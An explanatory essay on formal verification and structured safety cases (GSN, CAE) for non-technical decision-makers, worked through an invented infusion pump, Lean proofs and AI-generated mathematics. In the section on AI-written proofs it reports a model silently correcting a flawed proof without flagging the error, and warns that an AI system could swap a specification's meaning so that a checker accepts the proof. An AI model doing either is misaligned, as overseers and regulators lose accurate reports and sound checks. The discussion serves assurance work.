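# Formal proofs and structured safety arguments as ways to demonstrate safety to non-technical decision-makers

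## What do formal proofs and structured safety arguments offer a decision-maker?

Formal proofs and structured safety arguments are two ways to show that a system is safe enough to use, and a developer may offer either or both. A formal proof shows mathematically that a design obeys a stated rule. A structured safety argument gives reasons, mostly in ordinary language, for accepting the whole system as safe, and ties each claim to evidence such as test results or records from use. The decision-maker who must accept or refuse the system may be a senior regulator, a minister, a company director or a judge. Decision-makers often have no training in formal logic and have to rely on work that other people wrote and checked.

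Neither method can guarantee that nothing will go wrong. The computer scientist John Rushby explains in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) that such a guarantee would require a developer to think of every circumstance the system will meet and everything in it that could fail, but developers have only finite resources for the search. A developer can instead give credible reasons to believe that the system will do no harm, with effort in proportion to the risk.

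### An invented example: a hospital infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes fluid, usually a drug, into a patient at a controlled rate. *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) is the final version of the advice for pump makers from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. The problems people reported most often to the FDA included software error messages, user mistakes, broken components, battery failures, alarm failures, and pumps that delivered too much or too little.

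As an invented example, a hospital uses a bedside pump to give patients a drug. A nurse loads the drug, types an hourly rate and presses start. The software calculates how far a motor should turn, and the motor pushes the drug into the patient's vein. More than 10 ml of this drug in an hour could harm a patient, so the hospital insists on one rule: the software must never deliver more than 10 ml in an hour, whatever the nurse types.

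The rule concerns only the software. When the FDA evaluates a real pump, it also counts the tubing, the power cord, any network connection, the room, the user and the patient as parts of the system.

### Formal verification and the safety case

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. For the invented pump, engineers would turn "never more than 10 ml in an hour" into a formula about volumes and times, then try to prove that the software, as modelled, obeys it on every possible run. Unlike testing, which examines a finite number of runs, a proof covers all the behaviour that the model allows. The guarantee holds within the model's assumptions, according to *Formal verification*, a reference page from IEEE, the engineers' professional body.

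A program called a proof checker can test whether each step of a proof follows the rules of logic. The researcher Bryan Parno writes in Communications of the ACM that if neither the checker nor the specification has bugs, the checker's approval means that the code is mathematically correct.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any property, such as security. For the pump, the safety case might open with the claim that the device is acceptably safe for routine use on a ward, then show how its makers dealt with overdose, infection, electric shock and every other hazard they found. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the loss of the Piper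 Alpha oil platform in 1988, after which industries including rail, nuclear, aviation, medical and defence adopted it.

Some developers write the argument as plain prose. Others use a structured argument notation, a fixed way of writing or drawing claims, reasoning and evidence that shows how they are linked. In a diagram, for example, a box that reads "the pump is acceptably safe" might sit above a box for each hazard, with the test reports at the bottom. The two best-known notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* says both are meant to explain how the available evidence can support a top-level claim.

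### What makes an argument valid, sound, deductive or inductive

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. A textbook example is that all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), by the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, considers what happens if "Socrates" is a cat named after the philosopher. The argument is still valid, but it is unsound because the premise that Socrates is a man is false, and checking the logic would not reveal that.

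The Socrates argument is deductive, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. In an inductive argument, the premises make the conclusion likely, but new evidence can still overturn it. If a thousand pumps have run for a year without an overdose, an overdose tomorrow is improbable but still possible.

Most safety arguments are inductive, as Hawkins notes, and a common step in them shows the reason. The software-safety researcher Patrick Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, sets it out like this:

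- The developers looked for hazards adequately.
- They have made every hazard they found acceptably small.
- Therefore every hazard is acceptably small.

An accident from a hazard that nobody thought of would disprove the conclusion without disproving either premise. A developer could make the step deductive by changing the first premise to "the developers found all the hazards". The conclusion would then follow with certainty, but the premise itself would be uncertain, since nobody can be sure of having found everything. A decision-maker who hears that an argument is "logically valid" therefore learns that its conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether those premises are true.

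### Three meanings of "formal"

People who recommend a "formal" safety argument may have quite different things in mind. Graydon separates three.

A notation with fixed syntax has rules about which elements may connect to which. GSN and CAE are formal in this sense. Their rules govern the diagram's structure, but the author can write almost anything in the boxes.

A formal argument can use symbols instead of words. An engineer could write "the thrust reversers are inhibited when the aircraft is not on the ground" as `¬on_grnd ⇒ ¬threv_en`, where `¬` means "not" and `⇒` means "implies". Somebody still has to explain in ordinary language what `on_grnd` and `threv_en` stand for.

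*Deduction instead of induction.* Here the premises guarantee the conclusion, whether the author uses symbols or words.

An argument can have some of these properties without the others. The Socrates argument is deductive but uses no symbols. A typical GSN safety case has a fixed syntax, but its sentences are in plain English and its reasoning is mostly inductive. When a developer tells a board that a safety argument is formal, the board ought to ask which sense the developer means, because a proof checker can test whether the conclusion follows only if the argument is both symbolic and deductive.

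A second confusion does more damage, because it concerns how much a proof covers. A proof about a design and a formalised safety argument both use symbolic logic, but they have different subjects. The proof about the invented pump would concern its software and the 10 ml rule. In a formalised safety argument, someone has rewritten the claims and inferences of the safety case itself in symbols, including claims about hazards, documents and people. Graydon quotes an example from earlier work by Rushby:

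`good_doc(approp_claim_doc) IMPLIES appropriate(claim, system, context)`

Roughly, if a certain document is good, the safety claim is the appropriate one for this system in this setting. A machine can work out what follows from that statement. Reviewers still have to read the document and decide whether it is good, and they then record their approval as a premise.

The proof about the design usually goes into the safety case as one item of evidence. According to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), developers have traditionally cited verification results at the points where the argument calls for evidence. In an example from *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy et al., 2025), which uses an automatic form of verification called model checking, the argument has to make three claims: that the specification correctly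 expresses the property people care about, that the check found no violation, and that a clean check justifies the conclusion. The tool's output supports only the second claim, and the other two rest on expert opinion.

Graydon goes further, arguing that program code is itself a kind of formal specification, so a proof that code matches a specification relates one formal text to another. Such a proof does not by itself establish a claim about a machine in the world. For the invented pump, it could cover what the software commands but not what enters the patient's vein.

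### Who decides, and what they need to know

In the United States, the maker of a new infusion pump normally has to persuade the FDA that the device is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market, and that it raises no different questions of safety. The agency recommends, without requiring it, that the maker present the information as a safety case. A regulator is only one of the people with a decision to make. In outline, and with the pump as the example:

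| Decision-maker | What they decide | What they most need to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether the maker may sell the pump, and for which uses | Which hazards the maker considered, how it controls them, and how good the evidence is |
| Board of the maker or the hospital | Whether to release or buy the pump and carry the liability | What could still go wrong, and under which conditions the safety claim stops holding |
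| Minister | Whether the rules for such devices are strict enough | What "safe enough" means here, and who chose that threshold |
| Court | Usually after an injury, whether the maker took the care that the law demands | What the maker knew and assumed at the time, and why it thought that was enough |
| Patients and the public | Whether to accept treatment, or to tolerate the device at all | What risk remains, in words they use themselves |

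Several of these people read the argument long after it was written. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group wants the case to inform decisions throughout the system's life about whether to deploy or change it, whether to collect more evidence and when to retire it. British military contractors have a similar duty, and the standard that Graydon cites also requires them to record the safety committee's key decisions. A judge or an accident investigator would look at that record first.

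Graydon also lists what a safety argument has to communicate if it is to do all this work. A reader should be able to find in it:

- the definition of "adequately safe" for this particular system;
- the way the system will keep risk under control;
- the designers' assumptions about how people will use it;
- the claims that, in the developers' view, the evidence supports;
- the safety considerations that developers and operators think matter most.

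His list of readers includes the engineers who create the design, the stakeholders who judge how safe the system is, certifiers and safety assessors, operators who change procedures, safety engineers who monitor the system in the field, and developers who later modify it. Very few of the items on the first list are mathematical. A proof that the pump's software stays within the 10 ml limit would be strong evidence for one claim, but a minister could not learn from it who chose that limit or what the designers assumed about tired nurses.

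Advocates of formal proof address non-technical decision-makers. At a conference in Cambridge in November 2024, Anjana Rajan, then an official in the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), presented mathematical proof as a source of greater certainty for developers, according to an ONCD readout (2024). *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*, a Brookings commentary by Tim Carstens and David Forscey, suggests that some formal methods could give the law a more objective standard of care when software makers face liability. Carstens and Forscey add that someone needs to begin educating technology decision-makers about these methods, which implies that the proofs do not yet persuade this audience without explanation.

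### The most checkable form has the fewest readers

A machine can check an argument step by step only if it is written in a language with exact rules, and few decision-makers read such languages. Graydon regards this as a drawback of formalising a safety argument. He points out that software engineers learn symbolic logic at university, but managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may never have done so. If their misunderstandings lead to more mistakes than the proof checker catches, the formal argument could leave the system less safe than the informal one.

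Making an argument harder to understand works against the purpose of a safety case. The British defence standard that Graydon quotes calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) calls for an argument that all of its stakeholders can understand.

Current tools have the same difficulty. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes CopilotVerifier, a verification tool meant for safety-critical software. The tool does most of its reasoning through complicated queries to an automatic logic solver, which its developers saw as an obstacle to certification. They added a setting that displays each thing the tool has proved and sketched a GSN diagram to show how those results could fit into an assurance case.

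People also face this barrier when they decide what to prove. According to *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), a survey of people in industry and universities, putting requirements into formal language is hard in itself, especially for non-experts. Any member of a hospital board can say whether the hospital wants the rule "never more than 10 ml in an hour", but far fewer could tell whether a formula states that rule.

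Rushby, in the earlier work that Graydon discusses, concludes from the same facts that if a machine can settle part of the argument, nobody needs to read that part line by line, and experts can focus on the premises that need human judgement. The two disagree about whether reviewers can judge a premise properly without following how the argument uses it. Graydon thinks they cannot, and he leaves it to experiments to determine whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

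A safety case in ordinary language can be read by more people, but more readers do not guarantee better checking. Hawkins names confirmation bias among the recognised faults of safety cases. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that agrees with them, and fluent writing can pass their bias on to the reader. Safety cases in plain English can also be hard to follow. The FDA asks manufacturers who use their own format to add an executive summary so that its reviewers can navigate the document.

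## What does a formal proof establish, and what does it leave to trust?

To verify a system formally, engineers write a specification, build a mathematical model of the system, prove that the model satisfies the specification, and run the proof through a proof checker. The infusion pump, with its limit of 10 ml an hour, is a simple enough example to follow through each step.

### The pump's proof, step by step

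To put the hospital's rule into a formula, the engineers give the software a counter, `d`, which records how many millilitres the pump has delivered in the current hour. The specification is that `d ≤ 10` at every moment of every possible run.

The model describes how `d` can change. The counter starts at 0, and after that only three things can happen:

- The software receives a request for an amount `x`, and `d + x` is at most 10. It delivers `x`, and the counter rises to `d + x`.
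- The software receives a request for an amount `x`, and `d + x` is more than 10. It delivers nothing, and the counter stays where it was.
- A new hour begins, and the counter goes back to 0.

If a nurse requests 4 ml and then 5 ml, the counter reads 9 ml. Another request for 3 ml would take it to 12 ml, so the software refuses it.

The engineers prove the property by induction, showing that it holds at the start and that no single event can break it. At the start `d` is 0, which is below 10. Suppose that `d` is at most 10 at some moment and one of the three events occurs. If the software delivers `x`, it has just checked that `d + x`, the new value of `d`, is at most 10. If the software refuses, `d` does not change. If a new hour begins, `d` becomes 0. So `d` never exceeds 10, however many events occur.

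Testing alone is not a practical way to show that a system is extremely reliable. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of airliners, where a critical failure must occur no more than about once in a billion flying hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours without a failure, or roughly 115,000 years. Manufacturers manage with far less testing because they have other reasons, before testing begins, to believe that the system has few or no critical faults. One such reason is that the system is correct against its specification.

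The last step is to check the proof. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematics so that a computer can check it. In Lean, the part of the pump's proof that deals with requests could look like this, with amounts in whole millilitres:

```
def deliver (d x : Nat) : Nat :=
  if d + x ≤ 10 then d + x else d

theorem stays_safe (d x : Nat) (h : d ≤ 10) :
    deliver d x ≤ 10 := by
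  unfold deliver
  split
  · assumption
  · assumption
```

The two lines that begin with `def` are the model, which gives the counter's new value after a request. The two lines that begin with `theorem` are the claim that if `d` is at most 10 before a request, it is at most 10 afterwards. Everything after `by` is the proof, which handles the case where the software delivers and the case where it refuses. A complete version would add the new hour and the induction over many events.

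### Two overdoses that leave the proof valid

Suppose the pump measures its output with a flow sensor, and the software runs the motor until the sensor has registered the amount `x`. If the sensor on one pump reads 5% low, the counter rises by only 0.95 ml for every 1 ml that enters the patient. When the counter reaches 10, the patient has received 10/0.95, or about 10.5 ml. The counter never passed its limit, and the proof is still correct.

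This failure lies in the model, because the engineers assumed that the sensor's reading equals the dose, and on this pump it does not. They could improve the model by allowing for a sensor that reads up to 5% low, and lower the limit in the software to 9.5 ml. The patient would then receive at most 9.5/0.95 = 10 ml. But the new proof assumes that no sensor reads more than 5% low, and only measurements on real sensors can support that assumption.

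The second overdose can happen even when every part works. The counter resets to 0 at the start of each clock hour. If a patient receives 10 ml at 2:58 and another 10 ml at 3:01, 20 ml enters the vein within minutes, even though the software has kept to its limit in both hours.

Here the fault is in the specification. The doctors who asked for "never more than 10 ml in an hour" meant any stretch of sixty minutes, but the engineers wrote a formula about clock hours. If the engineers had specified a total of at most 10 ml in any sixty minutes, they could not have completed the proof, because this software breaks that rule. The failed attempt would probably have led them to the problem at 2:58. Formal verification can therefore expose the clock-hour mistake only after somebody has written down the right rule.

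A technician with a measuring cylinder could find the bad sensor, but finding the clock-hour mistake requires someone who knows how quickly the drug leaves the body. That person may never have seen a formula like `d ≤ 10`.

A specification can also be too weak. A pump that never delivers anything keeps `d` at 0 and so satisfies the rule, but it would be useless to the patient and perhaps dangerous.

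*Assurance Cases and their Evidence Arguments* (Rushby, 2016) reported that no aircraft incident had come from programmers implementing their software requirements wrongly, while several had come from faults in the requirements themselves. This suggests that even in a careful industry, code can meet its requirements and still contribute to an incident because the requirements are wrong. Aviation software mostly relied on reviews and tests, so Rushby's observation does not measure how well proofs perform.

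### What a reader can skip

Someone who trusts the checker does not need to read the proof steps, which in the Lean example are everything after `by`. The steps could be clumsy or run to a million lines without affecting whether the theorem holds.

Relying on a proof checker mostly means trusting a small part of its software. Designers usually put the rules of logic into a small core program, often called the kernel, and make every proof pass through it. The software that searches for proofs can be large and full of bugs without undermining the result, because the kernel will reject a bad proof wherever it came from. Specialists can study the kernel closely, and a cautious buyer can have a second, independently written checker test the same proof.

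A reader should still ask about two loopholes. Lean lets an author write the word `sorry` in place of a missing step, which is useful for work in progress but leaves a gap in a finished proof. An author can also add axioms, which are statements that the checker accepts without proof. If one is false, the checker may approve a false theorem. A specialist can find either loophole in a few minutes.

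The rest needs human judgement:

| Part of the verification | In the pump example | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | `d` stays at or below 10, counted by clock hour | People who know what the patient needs |
| Assumptions in the model | The sensor reading equals the dose | Engineers, by measuring real pumps |
| Proof steps | The induction | A proof checker |
| Proof checker | Lean's kernel | Specialists, or a second checker |
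| Link to the device | The pump runs the software that the engineers modelled | Engineers and inspectors |

*Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (Rushby, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of doubt. "Logic doubt" is doubt about the reasoning, which a machine can almost entirely remove. "Epistemic doubt" is doubt about what people know of the system, including whether they have left something out, and human reviewers are needed to address it.

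Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who wrote that even in theory one can prove only that a program satisfies a formal specification. Whether the text of that specification "actually does something useful is an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument." Jones was a key member of the IBM team in Vienna that created VDM, an early method for writing formal specifications, so he had no reason to disparage formal methods.

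His point would still apply if proof tools were stronger. A more powerful prover could confirm that the pump obeys the clock-hour formula on an even larger model, and the patient would still get 20 ml. Engineers can prove that one formula follows from a more general one, but somebody still has to compare the most general formula with what people want, and no proof covers that comparison.

### The dispute over proving programs correct

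In 1979, long before proof checkers were in wide use, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, which attacked the idea that proofs could make software trustworthy. They began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Someone with a new proof explains it to colleagues, who look for errors, and a journal sends it to referees. If the theorem is interesting, other people use it, simplify it, extend it and find new proofs of it, and a mistake is likely to surface along the way. In their view, a written proof only starts this process, and mathematicians believe a theorem because it has survived the scrutiny.

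De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that proofs about programs would never get such treatment. These proofs are long and dull, and each concerns a single program that its owners will soon change. Nobody would explain one to a friend over coffee or build a new theory on it. The three also expected the specifications of real programs to be long and messy, and pointed out that the step from what people want to a formal specification must be informal. They imagined a programmer who feeds a program into an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find thousands of lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED", and they doubted that this output would give him good reason for confidence.

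Edsger Dijkstra, a founder of the study of program correctness, dismissed an earlier version of the paper as a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. Leslie Lamport, another pioneer, answered that a theorem either follows from the axioms or it does not, and that mathematicians do not settle the question by vote. Lamport was right about what makes a theorem true, but De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were asking when a person has good reason to believe it, and a proof that nobody has checked gives very little reason.

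The philosopher James Fetzer reopened the debate in 1988 with *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He thought that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had identified the wrong obstacle. Having more people read the proofs would not help, he argued, because a proof can cover only the program's text. A running program is a physical process, and what it will do is a matter of observation. One can prove things about an abstract machine because its rules hold by definition, whereas the rules for a real chip are claims about silicon and electricity that could be false. Fetzer concluded that nobody can prove that a program running on a real machine will behave correctly.

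Ten computer scientists replied in a joint letter in 1989. They attacked the journal for printing the article and accused Fetzer of misrepresenting their field, since people who verified programs did not claim to prove things about physical hardware. The logician Jon Barwise responded more calmly that year. He accepted that a mathematical model differs from the thing it describes, but observed that this is true of all applied mathematics. Engineers rely on measurements of steel when they calculate the load on a bridge, and they still do the calculation even though the steel might be bad.

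Fetzer's argument is correct, and the pump with the bad sensor is an example of it. A decision-maker has reason to object when a salesperson says that someone has "mathematically proved" a device safe, because the proof is about a model of the device. The argument doesn't give engineers a reason to avoid proofs.

Machine checking has since answered a large part of the objection from De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. They were right that hardly anyone would read long proofs about programs, but a checker can now verify those proofs without a human reading them. Mathematicians have also used checkers on proofs that are hard to review. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof depended on large computer calculations, and after years of work the referees said they were only 99% certain of it. Hales then led a team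 that rewrote the whole proof for proof checkers, finishing in 2014.

Social scrutiny has shifted to the proof checker. Thousands of people use the same few checkers, and a flaw in one would interest many specialists, so checkers get the attention that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought no program proof would ever attract. Their objection still applies to the specification of a particular pump, which only a handful of engineers may ever read. Machine checking also doesn't answer Fetzer's argument, because a checker can't inspect a physical part such as a flow sensor.

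### Proofs written by AI

For most of this history, people wrote the proofs, and the work was slow. In 2026, AI systems began to produce them in large numbers. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies reporting advances.

In August OpenAI released solutions to ten old problems in mathematics and computer science. According to Quartz (2026), all ten came with Lean proofs that contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the solutions' correctness, although its AI system produced the arguments.

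The next release, which OpenAI announced on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, was far larger and covered a broad range of new results from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the 722 manuscripts formed 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Many of the manuscripts had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain problems, which it promised to fix quickly.

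OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error, a plus where there should have been a minus or the reverse. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, adds that all three belonged to a cluster without Lean proofs. A proof checker is designed to catch this kind of error. Three papers are too few to measure how much safer the checked results are, but the mathematician Andrew Sutherland also expects the problems to be among the unchecked ones. He thinks that most of the results will prove correct or repairable and that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*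 (2026) reports.

In pure mathematics too, a checker can approve a proof of the wrong theorem, as happened with the clock-hour mistake. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of results had a complete Lean proof. It adds that four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in Lean matched the original problems.

A Lean proof also does not guarantee that the prose version of the same proof is sound, though AI developers often publish the two together and readers assume that it does. One example that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* needs only school algebra. The theorem, which is true, is that `x³ − x² − x + 1` is never negative when `x` is at least −1. They wrote a bad proof of it, based on the false claim that the expression equals `(x − 1)(x + 1)²`. At `x = 0`, the first expression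 is 1 and the second is −1. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate this proof into Lean. Without pointing out the error, the model used the right factors, `(x − 1)²(x + 1)`, and returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" could have concluded that the written proof was sound.

The same thing happened with a much more important result. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and published Lean code alongside the paper. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two. One bound in the paper requires control over four extra derivatives of a function (a derivative is a rate of change), while the nearest statement in Lean requires five. The Lean version is therefore weaker, and it uses a different calculation. At another point, both the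 bound and the reasoning behind it differ.

They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution to the problem but that the paper describes something else, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI has said that its models may have found two distinct proofs. For mathematicians this is untidy but probably harmless. But a regulator who accepted a clear written explanation because a machine had checked the proof might be trusting an argument that no machine had checked.

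Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Their result concerns all possible texts, so a doctor and an engineer can still agree on what "an hour" means in a particular one.

Mathematicians now have too few of the readers that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought a proof needed. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading user of Lean, looked through thirty of the October manuscripts, judged seven relevant and found only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician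 found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. When OpenAI announced later in October that its model had proved part of another famous problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics, it withheld the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists will decide what to do with the proof, and they want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it, Hindustan Times reports.

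These results are all in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and none of them shows that a device is safe. But an AI system that can prove theorems this difficult should find it easy to prove theorems about an infusion pump. The system doesn't need to be trustworthy for its proof to count, because the checker applies the same rules to every author. However, it must not choose the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues warn that an AI system whose only target is a proof that Lean accepts could easily change the meaning of a statement to reach it. Such a system could not prove that the pump never delivers more than 10 ml in any sixty minutes, because the claim is false, but it could produce an accepted proof if it replaced "any sixty minutes" with "any clock hour".

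## How does a structured notation set out a safety argument?

Even a perfect proof about the infusion pump would support only one claim in its safety case. Whoever approves the pump also needs to see the other claims, the evidence for each, and how the claims together support the conclusion that the pump is safe. GSN and CAE are designed to show all of this, and both draw on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin.

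### Toulmin's model of an argument

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Toulmin describes how people defend a claim when someone questions it. Suppose a speaker claims that Harry is a British subject, and gives as grounds that he was born in Bermuda. A listener may accept the grounds and still ask what they have to do with the claim. The speaker then needs a warrant, a general rule that connects the two. Here, the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. The word "generally" leaves room for a rebuttal, a circumstance in which the rule would not apply, such as Harry having become an American.

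An argument about the pump's flow sensors has the same parts. The engineers claim that no sensor on the hospital's pumps reads more than 5% low. Their grounds are that they tested 200 sensors and found none that did. The warrant is that sensors from one production line behave alike. A possible rebuttal is that dried drug builds up inside a sensor after months of use.

Rushby thinks it unfortunate that Toulmin still influences safety cases. He points out that logic separates reasoning from subject matter, so anyone who knows A, and knows that A implies B, can conclude B whatever A and B stand for. Toulmin had in mind disputes about matters such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises, and his model gives up that separation. The disagreement makes little practical difference for the sensors. A logician would call "sensors from one production line behave alike" a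 premise and Toulmin would call it a warrant, but either way someone who knows about sensors has to judge it, so the author has to write it down.

### The elements of GSN

Researchers at the University of York created GSN in the early 1990s, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group acknowledges Toulmin as a heavy influence on its early development. The notation has six main elements:

| Element | Shape | What the author writes in it | Example for the pump |
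|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | "The flow sensor never reads more than 5% low" |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below it support the goal above | "Argument over each listed cause of overdose" |
| Solution | Circle | The name of an item of evidence | "Sensor calibration report" |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | A definition, or a pointer to background information | "Ward 7: adult surgical patients, one nurse to four beds" |
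| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | "Sensors from one production line behave alike" |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a claim or a strategy | "Hospital policy sets this drug's limit by the hour" |

Solid arrows point from a claim to whatever supports it. An author may support a goal with other goals, a strategy or a solution. A strategy can lead only to goals, so evidence must support a stated claim. Hollow arrows attach contexts, assumptions and justifications to a goal or a strategy. The diagram may not contain loops, so a claim cannot support itself through a chain of other claims. A small hollow diamond under a goal means the author has not yet developed the argument for it.

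The notation also has rules of grammar. A goal must be a single statement with a subject and a verb, and the UK Ministry of Defence adds that it should be unambiguous and either true or false. A solution must be a noun phrase, such as "sensor calibration report". Because a noun phrase is not a claim, the author has to state in the goal above it what the report is supposed to show, and a reader can then dispute that.

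An argument can follow all of these rules and still be nonsense. The GSN standard gives the example of an argument that "the System is safe" because "the sky is blue", which software that checked only shapes, arrows and grammar would accept. The working group says that using GSN does not show that an argument is true. The notation also does not prevent ambiguity, because the boxes contain ordinary English. When a requirement says that a warning light "shall flash momentarily", a British reader expects a brief flash, but an American reader may expect a flash in a moment's time. The standard also lists words, such as "appropriate", "effective" and "normal", that mean almost nothing until the author defines them.

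For a long time, the notation had no specific way to show Toulmin's rebuttal, or counter-argument. Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019) noted this gap in both GSN and CAE in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*. The 2021 edition of the GSN standard added a way for reviewers to attach an objection, or defeater, to any part of the diagram.

### CAE and the missing reasons

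CAE comes from Adelard, a London safety consultancy. An author states a claim, supports it with narrower claims or evidence, and links the two with an argument that explains why the support is enough. The two notations look much alike, but according to Rushby they differ in emphasis. The explanation in a CAE argument can be long, while a GSN author relies more on the shape of the diagram.

GSN and CAE also differ in what an author can leave out. In GSN, the strategy connecting a goal to the goals below it is optional, and so is the justification. CAE requires both an argument and its justification wherever one claim depends on others. Rushby sees a danger in GSN's permissiveness, because readers who find no stated reason may each supply a different one.

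A common step in a safety argument is to infer that a whole system has a property because every part has it. This can work for some properties, such as a program never stopping with an error while running. But safe wheels, a safe rudder and safe wings do not guarantee a safe aeroplane. In CAE, the author should therefore include a "side-warrant", a statement of the conditions under which the step holds.

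Adelard has catalogued several standard kinds of step, and three of them describe what happens when engineers use a formal proof in a safety case:

- In a concretion step, the author replaces a claim with a more precise one. The pump's engineers replace "never more than 10 ml in an hour" with a formula about a counter.
- In a calculation step, the author derives a claim by working it out, and a machine-checked proof counts as working it out. Lean confirms that the model obeys the formula.
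- In a substitution step, the author carries a claim over from one thing to another that is close enough for the purpose. The engineers say that the real pump behaves as the model does.

A proof checker tests only the calculation. The engineers made the clock-hour mistake in the concretion step, and the bad sensor undermines the substitution step.

### The pump argument on one ward

Suppose the hospital asks for a GSN argument before it uses the pump on Ward 7, a surgical ward. The engineers have lowered the software's limit to 9.5 ml to allow for a sensor that reads up to 5% low. The top goal is "The risk of overdose from the pump is acceptable on Ward 7". One context box describes the ward, and another gives the hospital's definition of "acceptable". The strategy is to address each of the three causes of overdose on the maker's list: the software allows too much, the sensor reads too low,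 or the limit is too high. Below the strategy are four goals, one for each cause and one for the list.

| Goal | Evidence | Step from the evidence to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The software never counts more than 9.5 ml in an hour | Lean proof; record of the software installed on the pump | Deductive inside the model, inductive from the model to the pump |
| The flow sensor never reads more than 5% low | Calibration report on 200 sensors | Inductive: other sensors, or older ones, may behave differently |
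| 10 ml of the drug in an hour does not harm the ward's patients | Dosing studies; review by the hospital's pharmacist | Inductive: a new patient may differ from those in the studies |
| The maker's list contains every cause of overdose | Hazard analysis; reports of overdoses from similar pumps | Inductive: the search may have missed a cause |

A maximum dose of 10 ml in an hour follows by arithmetic from the goals about the software and the sensor. If that amount is harmless and the list is complete, no cause of overdose remains. The step to the top goal is therefore very nearly deductive, but only because so much of the doubt lies in the goal about the list.

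A nurse might reject that goal at once. If someone fills the pump with the drug at double strength, 10 ml contains as much of the drug as 20 ml should, even though the software, the sensor and the limit all work as described in the argument. She can spot this without formal logic if she finds a box with the claim that the list is complete and remembers a cause that is missing from it.

The diagram does not show the reader which steps are weak, because Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses the same solid arrow for arithmetic as for a generalisation from 200 sensors. The standard's wording does not help much either. It defines an arrow to lower goals as a claim that they are "sufficient to establish" the upper one, but its advice to reviewers describes safety arguments as "generally inductive". An author can flag a weak step by marking its arrow with a small square, which refers the reader to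 a separate argument about how far to trust that step.

### Where a clinician could find the clock-hour mistake

The phrase "in an hour" appears in two of the four goals. It means a clock hour in the goal about the software and any sixty minutes in the goal about the drug. Both goals are true as their authors understand them, but the patient can receive almost 20 ml within minutes.

The diagram looks correct because every goal has evidence, every arrow follows the notation's rules, and the words match. Splitting the review by expertise would make the flaw harder to spot, because an engineer checking the software branch and a clinician checking the drug branch would each find their own branch correct.

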